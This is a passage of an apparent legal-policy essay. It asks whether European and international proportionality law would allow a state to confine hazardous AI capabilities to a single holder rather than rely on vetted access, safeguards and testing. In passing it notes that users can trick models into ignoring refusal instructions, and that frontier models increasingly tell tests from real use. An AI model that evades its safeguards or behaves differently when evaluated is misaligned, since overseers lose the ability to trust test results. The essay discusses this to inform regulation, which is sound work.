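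Principle 54 applies only to derogation, so it doesn't prevent a state from acting on forecasts through ordinary limitations. An ordinary limitation on Article 19 requires a pressing need, and a government can reasonably argue that stopping an irreversible release is pressing even if no attack is imminent. Principle 53 requires a state to use ordinary limitations where they would be adequate. A government that wants to restrict dangerous models permanently should therefore pass a law under the ordinary rules and defend it on the evidence.

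### Strict and lenient review in Europe

EU law contains similar rules, and these are binding. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action may not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the aims of the EU's treaties. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The Charter protects expression and scientific research, and unlike the Covenant it also protects property and the freedom to run a business.

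How much these rules constrain a legislature depends on how closely judges review its decisions. The lenient approach comes from the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990). The EU's governments, acting through the Council, had banned five hormones used to fatten livestock. Drug companies and others argued that inspectors could not enforce the ban, that it would create a black market, that consumer information would calm the public just as well, and that traders would suffer heavy losses.

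The judges set out the proportionality steps, including the duty to choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures. But they held that, because the treaty gave the Council political responsibility for agriculture, they could strike down its choice only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". They declined to investigate the companies' claim that science had shown the hormones to be safe, holding that disagreement among national authorities about the danger was enough to put a ban within the Council's discretion.

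*Fedesa*'s treatment of alternatives is especially relevant to vetted access. A milder option was to permit only the "natural" hormones, but the Council argued that this would require expensive controls that might not work. Nobody contradicted that claim, and the Court upheld the ban. An EU legislature could similarly argue that an AI capability must be restricted to an exclusive holder because vetting users is expensive and may not work. That might be enough under *Fedesa*, whereas the American government lost in *Playboy* because it could not prove that an untried alternative would fail.

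Judges apply stricter review, though, when a law restricts rights more important than a farmer's choice of hormones. In its 2014 *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment, the same court strictly reviewed an EU directive that made companies store records of everyone's phone and internet use, and struck it down because it interfered so seriously with privacy. An AI company complaining about lost revenue would probably get the lenient review. If a law barred researchers from publishing or exposed users' conversations to monitoring, those researchers or users would have a stronger argument for strict review.

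The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. Its Article 10 permits limits on expression that are "necessary in a democratic society" for listed purposes, including national security and public safety. The court allows states a margin of appreciation, meaning some freedom to judge whether a restriction is needed, and widens or narrows it according to the circumstances. It supervises restrictions on expression strictly, and a state must establish the need for them convincingly.

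### The Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

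Proportionality limits each of these powers. The Act lets the Commission request restrictions only where they are necessary and appropriate, and Article 5(4) of the Treaty also applies. The Act also requires the Commission to take some steps before others. For example, it may test a model for compliance only if the documents prove insufficient, although it may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. Withdrawing a model would be hard to defend if the developer could remove the risk equally well by installing a safeguard within a week.

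Disputes are likely to begin over how much testing the Commission can demand. Mougán and colleagues apply the usual proportionality tests to evaluations. The regulator must require evaluations consistently, and the burden is too heavy only if it clearly outweighs the benefit. Regulators also have some discretion when a decision depends on a complex assessment of evidence that a court could not improve on in hindsight.

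They complain that nobody has a method for deciding when a particular evaluation is proportionate, and they want scientists to develop such methods. Without them, regulators have to rely more on value judgments and may demand too little or too much.

Suppose a model cannot answer basic questions about growing a pathogen. Requiring a laboratory trial with volunteers would be disproportionate, because the trial would be expensive and the regulator would probably learn nothing new from it. If a stronger model answers expert questions well, such questions can no longer rule out the danger. A trial may then be the least burdensome way to find out whether the model gives real uplift, so requiring one can be proportionate.

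The Act gives the Commission no power to make a chosen operator the exclusive holder of a model, and it does not cover AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Creating an exclusive holder in Europe would therefore need a new law, probably a national one, and its defenders would have to address the judgments on state monopolies.

### Why Austria's broadcasting monopoly failed

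The European Court of Human Rights' *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993) is the strongest precedent against an exclusive holder. Austrian law reserved radio and television for the Austrian Broadcasting Corporation. One applicant, a residents' association in Linz whose development had 458 flats and 30 businesses, wanted to run a small cable channel about members' rights, but the authorities refused it a licence. Other applicants wanted to set up local radio stations, including one that would broadcast in German and Slovene.

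Austria argued that only a monopoly could guarantee objective reporting, a diversity of opinions and balanced programmes. The judges accepted that this aim was legitimate and that the monopoly could contribute to it. But they held that a public monopoly restricts expression more than any other way of protecting these values, so only a pressing need could justify it.

Austria could not show a pressing need for its broadcasting monopoly. Because of technical progress, a shortage of frequencies no longer justified the restriction, as the government accepted. Foreign stations already aimed programmes at Austrian audiences, and an Austrian court had allowed cable companies to retransmit them. Most importantly, other countries used less restrictive systems, such as licences with conditions or private participation in the national broadcaster. Austria replied that its market was too small and that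 private monopolies would form. The judges pointed to European countries of similar size where public and private stations coexisted under rules against private monopolies, and ruled unanimously against Austria.

A neighbour's more relaxed rule is usually weak evidence in European law, but it counted for much more here because Austria had claimed that nothing except a monopoly would work, and its neighbours' experience contradicted this. Austria had not argued that it wanted an unusually high level of diversity. A government that says only an exclusive holder can keep a hazardous capability safe would be open to the same reply if another country ran a vetted-access scheme for years without serious misuse.

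*Concurring Opinion of Mr. L. Loucaides* (Loucaides, 1992), written at an earlier stage, went further and argued that freedom of expression cannot be meaningful in a modern democracy if a monopoly blocks access to the mass media. On this view, the comparison with milder measures hardly matters, because the monopoly destroys the right itself. The argument would have some force against a state that reserved all advanced AI for one holder, but much less against a rule covering a single hazardous capability, since people could still use AI for almost everything else.

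In the later Austrian case *Tele 1 Privatfernsehgesellschaft mbH v. Austria* (2000), a company wanted to set up a television transmitter in Vienna. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation for the years when Austria allowed no private television at all, but none for the period after private companies could broadcast by cable, which most Viennese households could receive. So a state may reserve one means of broadcasting for itself if outsiders have a realistic alternative. Similarly, a government that reserved an AI capability for one holder would have a stronger case if excluded researchers could use a comparable model under supervision, or at least submit their work to the holder.

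### What the Swedish alcohol cases allow

The European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Harry Franzén* (1997) is more favourable to monopolies, but it supports less than it first appears to. Sweden reserved the retail sale of wine, strong beer and spirits for a state company, Systembolaget, to reduce the harm from drinking. Prosecutors charged Franzén with selling wine without a licence on 1 January 1995, the day the law came into force. He argued that the monopoly breached EU law.

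The judges upheld the monopoly. They accepted that it served public health but did not ask whether a milder system would have protected health equally well. A treaty article allowed states to keep commercial monopolies that did not discriminate against goods from other member states, and the judges examined whether Systembolaget's rules met that condition. The company chose products partly by blind tasting. It had to give suppliers reasons for rejecting a product, and they could appeal to an independent board. It also had to import any drink that a customer ordered and paid for.

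The judges looked mainly at the rules. In the first eight months of 1996, Systembolaget accepted 85 of 227 Swedish offers (37%) and 619 of 10,484 offers from other member states (6%). The judges listed these figures but drew no conclusion from the gap, which may have had innocent causes. A hospital or security firm denied access to an AI system would want judges to examine the holder's actual decisions as well as its published criteria.

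Sweden lost on a related rule, which allowed only companies with a production or wholesale licence to import alcohol. Applicants paid 25,000 kronor, which they did not get back if they were refused. Licence holders also paid annual fees and generally needed storage space. Sweden had issued 223 licences, almost all to traders established in Sweden. The judges applied the ordinary test and found that Sweden had not proved that the rules were proportionate or that a less restrictive system would fail to protect health.

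Private customers then challenged another part of the system at the European Court of Justice in *Klas Rosengren and Others v. Riksåklagaren* (2007). Several Swedes had ordered Spanish wine by post, and customs officers confiscated it. Swedish law required them to order through Systembolaget, which charged a 17% margin. Sweden argued that the ban on private imports limited drinking. Systembolaget could refuse an order, but there was no evidence that it had ever done so because a customer wanted too much alcohol. The judges concluded that the ban was more a way to favour Systembolaget than to reduce drinking, so it failed the suitability test.

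Sweden's second argument was that the ban protected young people. The judges answered that it applied to adults as well, and that Systembolaget's own age checks were not completely reliable. They accepted that a form on which recipients declared that they were over 20 might work equally well. People can easily lie on such a form, and nobody would accept an equivalent for biological weapons. But the judges compared the alternative with what the monopoly achieved in practice, and a government defending an exclusive AI holder would likewise have to compare vetted access with the holder's real record on leaks, theft and staff misuse.

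In the 2022 report *Alcoholic Goods and Sweden*, Butler found that both Swedish policy and EU law had changed since *Franzén* and that the monopoly's compatibility with EU law was now questionable.

### Gambling and the control of the holder

The gambling cases settled whether a state may prefer a monopoly to several licensed competitors, a question *Franzén* had left open. In *Läärä* (1999), Finland had given one public body the sole right to run slot machines and prosecuted a man whose company ran machines from a British supplier. He argued that Finland could have licensed private operators under a code of conduct instead. The European Court of Justice held that Finland could choose between the two systems, provided that its choice was not disproportionate. The Court reasoned that a single operator required to hand over its proceeds for public purposes kept gambling under control and reduced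 the risk of fraud. It made no difference that other countries used different systems.

*Stoß* (2010) made such monopolies harder to defend. German states had reserved sports betting for public operators to protect people from addiction. But those operators advertised heavily, and the authorities tolerated or encouraged private gambling on machines that were more addictive than sports betting. The court held that German judges could reasonably conclude that the monopoly was not a suitable way to fight addiction, because Germany was not pursuing that aim consistently and systematically. It also held that a state does not need a study proving that a measure is proportionate before adopting it.

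In *Zeturf* (2011), an online betting company in Malta challenged the French monopoly on bets placed away from racecourses. The judges accepted that a state may decide that only a single, strictly controlled operator can provide a particularly high level of protection. But they told the French court to check that France really wanted that level of protection, that the state's control over the operator worked in practice, and that the operator's advertising went no further than the aim required.

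This lets judges partly check a government that justifies a monopoly by announcing a very low tolerance for risk. The state may still choose its level of protection, but its other conduct has to be consistent with that choice. Leaving equally capable models on public sale would undermine a claim to accept almost no risk, much as underinclusiveness undermines a government's justification for a restriction in American law.

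### How far the conditions fit AI

Together, these judgments require a pressing need, consistent pursuit of the aim and strict public control of the monopoly holder. These conditions were easier to apply to shops and slot machines than to AI, partly because those monopolies excluded rival sellers while customers kept access. Anyone old enough could buy wine from Systembolaget, for example. An exclusive holder of an AI capability might exclude customers as well, which is a much heavier restriction.

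The closest AI equivalent of Systembolaget would be one custodian that runs a dangerous model and serves everyone who passes a check. This arrangement has a security advantage. If each holder of a model's weights has a 1% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten holders loses them is nearly 10%. With one holder it is 1%, unless the single target attracts much more determined thieves. Users who access the model through the custodian's servers don't hold the weights, so admitting them creates no more copies to steal. They could misuse the model, but vetting addresses that risk. The risk of theft is therefore a much stronger reason to have one custodian than to have one user.

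A pressing need can also disappear, as Austria's need for a broadcasting monopoly did once foreign programmes reached its homes. A comparable open-weight model from abroad could similarly weaken the case for giving one holder exclusive control of an AI capability, perhaps within months. The law that created the holder would therefore need frequent reviews.

The strongest reason to distinguish AI from these cases is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. If Austria had licensed private radio and disliked the result, it could have tightened the licences. If Sweden had let supermarkets sell wine and drinking had risen, it could have restored the monopoly, though more people would have become ill in the meantime. A court can reasonably expect a state to try the milder measure first, or to learn from a neighbour that has tried it. A state cannot try out an open-weight release in this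 way, and it would gain little from watching a neighbour allow one, because the model would then be available everywhere and a later restriction would protect little.

A state can still try vetted access on a small scale, but withdrawing a user's account would come too late if the user's first successful misuse produced a pathogen. Withdrawal might come soon enough to stop many cyberattacks, which often involve several steps that an operator can see. A judge who accepted the irreversibility argument for biological capabilities could consistently reject it for some hacking capabilities, and should make the government argue its case for each capability separately.

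The courts also left states a lot of room on gambling because countries differ in their moral and cultural attitudes to it. That reason doesn't apply as easily to AI restrictions, since almost everyone agrees that a pandemic or a blackout would be terrible. People disagree about facts, such as whether safeguards hold and how often vetted users break the rules. Judges may still defer to officials because these facts are uncertain and technical, but they should do so less as evidence accumulates.

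The consistency requirement would be hard for a government holder to meet. If the stated aim is to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the holder is an intelligence agency that uses the model for its own attacks abroad, excluded companies will argue that the real aim is to gain an advantage. The government could answer that it aims to prevent only unauthorised attacks. The court might accept this, but it would then have to weigh the value of an advantage for one state, which is harder to describe as protecting the public.

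Control of the holder is the condition that changes most between gambling and AI. In the gambling cases, the authorities supervised an operator that might be tempted to sell too much. An AI holder might have the capability stolen, misuse it or use its position against political opponents, and if the holder is a government agency, the state would be supervising itself. The Siracusa Principles address part of this problem. Principle 24 requires parliament, the courts or other competent independent bodies to control the state organs that maintain public order, and Principle 20 requires the state to show that limits on certain rights do not impair democracy.

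For an AI holder, this would mean at least an outside body that can see usage logs and security tests and has the authority to stop a use. Systembolaget's suppliers could get reasons for a refusal and appeal to an independent board. A hospital that wanted a restricted model to find weaknesses in its own network would have a strong case for the same treatment, although the holder might have to keep some of its reasons secret.

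## The case that concentrated control can pass the tests

European judges have accepted a single operator when the state could show a pressing need and kept the operator under strict control. Defenders of concentrated control think that a few AI capabilities meet that standard. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some capabilities would allow one person or a small group to cause mass, irreversible harm.
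2. If many people hold such a capability, everyone's safety depends on the least careful or most malicious of them.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so a mistake about who should have them is permanent.
4. Milder measures therefore leave more risk than the state has decided to accept.
5. So the state must confine the capability to a single holder that it can hold accountable.

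These steps come from different places, and the writers who give the best support for the first three do not endorse the fifth.

### Why the number of holders matters

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that life without a government is dangerous because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. He concluded that everyone is better off giving up private force to a sovereign who protects them all. Modern states apply this principle most firmly to weapons that can kill many people at once, so citizens may own kitchen knives but not nerve gas. On this reasoning, a state should also bar citizens from having sufficiently hazardous AI capabilities.

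The risk of misuse, like the risk of theft, grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total yearly risk is about 0.1% with ten holders, 9.5% with a thousand, and 63% with ten thousand.

When many well-intentioned people can each take an action alone, someone will probably misjudge it and go ahead, even if it is very unwise. Nick Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If ten developers must each decide whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes.

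This arithmetic supports limiting the number of holders, but not necessarily to one. If each holder poses a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, twenty holders together pose a yearly risk of 0.2%, which equals the strictest limit in the invented example of safeguards, vetted access and an exclusive holder.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity, and destroyed many cities.

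Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

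The danger in step 1 is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still meet this definition. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. An AI model that helps a gang disable one hospital does not qualify unless it makes such attacks easy enough for hundreds of gangs.

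Bostrom finds that none of several milder measures is a general solution. Censorship only delays the danger because other people rediscover the secret. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. He also estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one such person or thousands to do its damage, and halving their number makes little difference across that range.

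The remedies he thinks could work in general are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the first with a device that everyone wears around the neck, whose cameras and microphones constantly feed AI systems that look for suspicious behaviour. He warns that such a system could amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not recommend building it or judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers.

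Neither remedy gives a single party exclusive control. The closest the paper comes is to suggest that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories could get it without owning the machines.

His nuclear thought experiment also shows how exclusive control can fail. He supposes that the American government bans nuclear physics outside its own secure facilities and that the Supreme Court allows this. Excluded students then guess the secret, careless employees leak it, spies steal it and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. If a hazardous AI capability were that easy to rediscover, confining it to one holder would fail the suitability test, and there would be no need to consider milder measures.

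Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets out a rough opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and governance stay weak. Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but thinks much disagreement about catastrophic risk comes down to which of the two hypotheses people believe. He adds that some dangers depend on circumstances as well as physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Better vaccines could therefore make a biological capability less dangerous, and a restriction that was once necessary could become unnecessary.

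### Acting before control becomes impossible

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, supports step 3 in detail. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies of a model on many chips, so a developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived.

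Control also becomes harder with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years at the slow rate, or about three in two years at the fast one. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. Because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to regain control, he recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report on capabilities.

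This matters for the necessity test because a court that waits for proof that milder measures have failed may get that proof only after stricter ones have become impossible. But Barnett's early steps are fairly mild, and he describes them as a way of keeping options open. The stricter regime he wants to keep available would ban large training runs for everyone, so under it a government laboratory that trained a catastrophically dangerous model would count as part of the danger.

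*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario closer to exclusive control, in which the American government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) into one project that it runs directly. Such a project might use so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would be a ban in practice. Excluded developers would then have no formal prohibition to challenge, so a court might never reach the four questions.

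### The Atomic Energy Act

Mark and Scher point to American nuclear law as a precedent for classifying AI research. They compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a five-member civilian commission. It made the commission the exclusive owner of plants for producing fissionable material and gave it title to all such material in the country, with compensation for the previous owners. Nobody could make an atomic weapon without the commission's authorisation. The Act also restricted data about weapons, about producing fissionable material and about using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, explains that such data was "born classified", even if the person who produced it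 had no connection with the government.

The monopoly did not cover research plants too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission had to distribute enough material for widespread independent research and could supply it for medical treatment, but never enough for a weapon. Licences for industrial use had to be non-exclusive, and the commission had to refuse or set conditions on any that would foster a private monopoly. An AI law on this model would create something like the single custodian that serves vetted outsiders.

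Nuclear controls have had mixed results. Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Spies helped, but it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Private groups have also been kept out in large part because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing them takes large plants that a state can find and inspect. Copying model weights is far easier. AI chips are more like fissile material because they are expensive and come from a few factories, so the analogy supports control over computing power better than control over models or research.

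The Act shows what Congress was willing to do, but judges rarely had to decide whether it was necessary. According to Quist, the government went to court only once to enforce the secrecy rules against a private party that refused to comply, in the *Progressive* case. Others complied when asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences about the hydrogen bomb from an article and destroyed 3,000 printed copies, and in the 1960s four companies abandoned their research on uranium centrifuges.

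### How proponents answer the four questions

Legitimate aim is the easiest requirement to meet, since preventing mass deaths qualifies under every version of the tests. Suitability is also fairly easy to show as long as nobody else offers a comparable model, because exclusive control only has to reduce the risk to some degree. On necessity, proponents argue that a state may choose to accept very little risk when the harm is irreversible, and that only a single holder can keep the risk that low.

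Bostrom argues that even people very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. But the destruction is a forecast, while the burden on excluded researchers and companies is certain. In Alexy's balancing formula, mass death scores 4 as a serious harm, and exclusion from a broad class of AI models might also score 4. Suppose the two interests have equal abstract weight, but the forecast is only half as reliable as the evidence of the burden. The ratio is then (4 × ½) ÷ 4 = ½, so the restriction fails.

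A narrow mandate is meant to solve this problem, and it also answers the American objection that a law is overinclusive. The rule would name a capability, such as designing a more transmissible virus, and leave the public free to use models for everything else. If that reduced the burden from serious to moderate, the ratio would rise to (4 × ½) ÷ 2 = 1, a stalemate, so the restriction could stand. Bostrom similarly limits his argument to the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, with 99% of the population as a rough threshold.

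Some proposals are broader. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a short list of prohibited capabilities, among them surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems. Those two prohibitions would cover much of what the leading developers are trying to do.

### Imperfect measures and failed measures

Step 3 is a reason to prevent the release of weights, but not to reject vetted access, which releases none. Step 4 therefore needs separate evidence that vetting fails, and under *Ashcroft*, showing that vetting has flaws would not be enough.

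Bostrom's paper does not provide this evidence. When he writes that milder measures are not general solutions, he means that they would not protect the world against every possible dangerous invention, but a court would be asking about one capability. For biology, he suggests background checks, stricter rules on who may buy equipment and closer monitoring of laboratories. He also thinks better screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference for the first few years, while a dangerous technology still needs specialist skills.

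His figures even support a rough defence of vetting. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the figure were one in a million, a group of 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. Vetting that caught four out of five of them would reduce this to 0.2%. Vetted access cuts the number of people with the capability from eight billion to 10,000, a far larger reduction than halving the number of dangerous people in the world, which may achieve little.

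Proponents reasonably reply that the real risk could be many times higher, because dangerous people do not apply for access at random and thieves can take over honest users' accounts. They add that the first misuse of a pathogen could be catastrophic. But both points support limiting access to a few well-guarded institutions about as well as they support limiting it to a single holder.

### Whether the holder is safer

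Step 5 assumes that the holder is less dangerous than the people it excludes. John Locke attacked a similar assumption in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), ridiculing the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions. Hobbes's sovereign makes no agreement with its subjects and so cannot break one. Proponents who want an accountable holder have already abandoned this part of Hobbes's theory.

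Nuclear history, much of it in Bostrom's paper, gives several reasons for doubt. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons and thought 8 the likely maximum. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A single holder is also always a group of people. During the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters had all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. The United States, the only country to use nuclear weapons in war, did so when no other country had them.

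Bostrom also describes a vulnerability in which the danger comes from a few powerful states with strong incentives to strike first. Taking a capability away from private citizens does not reduce this danger, and giving one state exclusive control could increase it if rivals feared that the state would use its lead. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that too much centralisation creates "brittle single points of failure", while too much distribution can start a race to the bottom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. The outcome depends on whether the people in control are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions.

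Proponents can reply that the holder need not be virtuous if someone supervises it, and that inspecting one laboratory is easier than inspecting a thousand. Bostrom suggests systems that operate only when several independent parties consent, and that show each official only the information they need. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided authority more simply. The Senate had to approve the commissioners, and the commission could produce bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

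This is a reasonable reply, but the government would then have to show, as in the gambling cases, that the supervision works in practice.

### Whether a capability can be separated

The narrow mandate works only if the law can separate a hazardous capability from the useful ones around it. Congress faced the same problem in 1946. According to Quist, Senator Johnson recalled that every scientist he had heard testify thought it impossible to separate the military uses of atomic energy from the peaceful ones. They described processing uranium for power as about 75% of the way to a weapon. Congress therefore controlled the whole field, including power generation.

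That arrangement lasted eight years. In 1954 the U.S. Congress passed a new Act, which declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses and gave American industry, which wanted to build reactors, access to much more information. Quist explains that the government could previously declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect national security, whereas the new test was whether publication posed an "undue risk". In his view, Congress also implicitly accepted that some countries might use American help with reactors to make weapons.

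AI has a similar problem, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm. That might cover many models that are harmless as sold, so a law using his definition would be hard to call narrow.

One reply is that the law can limit how much help people get without trying to separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. In 1946 outsiders could have fissionable material, but not enough for a bomb. An AI custodian could likewise help a hospital test its own network but refuse to help it test anyone else's.

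The harder problem is that a narrow mandate relies on safe public models, which is in tension with step 4. If developers can reliably keep a hazardous capability out of the models they sell, then safeguards already protect against misuse by the public. The only remaining reason to have one holder is the risk that somebody steals or misuses an unrestricted version at one of several developers. If developers cannot keep the capability out, the rule has to cover whole models, and the mandate is no longer narrow.

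Proponents can escape part of this dilemma by distinguishing between kinds of safeguard. A user may be able to trick a model into ignoring its instructions to refuse, but will find it harder to extract knowledge the model never learned. Developers could leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training of public models and let only the custodian train on it. This could work for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, but it is much less promising for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that makes the models useful.

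## The case that milder measures are enough

The argument for an exclusive holder depends on showing that nothing milder reduces the risk enough. Opponents answer that governments have hardly tried the milder measures, and that a fair comparison would be between an exclusive holder and all of those measures combined. The measures include punishing harmful uses under existing law, requiring safeguards and testing, giving defenders early access to strong models, and securing the software, laboratories and DNA suppliers that attackers exploit. Opponents would also judge each model by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do.

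Milder measures can be enough when they are combined. In the invented example, vetted access left a yearly risk of 0.3% and an exclusive holder left 0.2%. If better-protected networks and laboratories prevented half of the remaining catastrophes, vetted access would leave 0.15%. That is below even the strictest limit in the example, so an exclusive holder would no longer be necessary. Proponents of an exclusive holder can reply that the same protection would cut its risk to 0.1%, but this helps them only if the state lowers its limit as soon as a milder package meets it, and a court would have reason to distrust a limit that moved in that way. A stronger objection is that the attackers who get past vetting may be the most skilled ones, in which case better protection would stop fewer than half of them.

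### Punishing misuse and testing models

Breaking into computers and making biological weapons are already crimes, and prosecutions burden the people who commit them, whereas restrictions on releasing a model mostly burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong, it responds to anticipated harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A statute that gave one laboratory sole control of a capability would have the first two, and an executive order to the same effect would have all three.

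In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. An AI law on the same pattern would punish someone who adapted a model for a criminal gang, but not a researcher who published one.

One objection to relying on punishment is that it comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for fraud, where a court can order repayment, but not for a pandemic. Prosecutors can also do little about attackers abroad. Making developers liable for misuse would give them a reason to prevent it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their earlier essay for the Knight Institute, that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish and that liability may discourage useful development.

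Safeguards and testing act before harm occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan regard testing before release as a fairly modest intervention, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. But they distrust safeguards inside the model. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or theft. They therefore want the main defences to be email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training.

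This is a problem for anyone who proposes safeguards as the less restrictive alternative, because the government could cite *AI as Normal Technology* against them. How often safeguards fail has to be measured, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

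### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open-weight models should be assessed by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases.

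*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a proposed six-step analysis. A government worried about a model that helps people grow a dangerous virus would first specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they would do. It would then assess the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place, such as checks on DNA orders. Next, it would measure how much risk the model adds and assess how hard that added risk is to defend against. Finally, it would state its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

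Suppose 2 in 100 volunteers complete a laboratory task with web search alone and 3 in 100 complete it with the model. The model has helped 1 more volunteer in 100, so a government that reported only the second figure would overstate the danger. If people can already download another model that gives the same help, the new one adds almost nothing.

This reasoning fits the legal tests well, because a restriction that removes a model but leaves people with equally good substitutes barely advances its aim, which counts against it on suitability and balance. But the 2024 paper's main finding was that the evidence was insufficient, not that the risk was low. Kapoor and colleagues also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

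Models have improved a great deal since then, but the evidence has improved less. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), researchers retrained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, compared it with other models, and judged its marginal risk to be small. But they acknowledged that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would find difficult, and that they could not retrain every rival model in the same way. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the extra risk from open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations as of November 2026 still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

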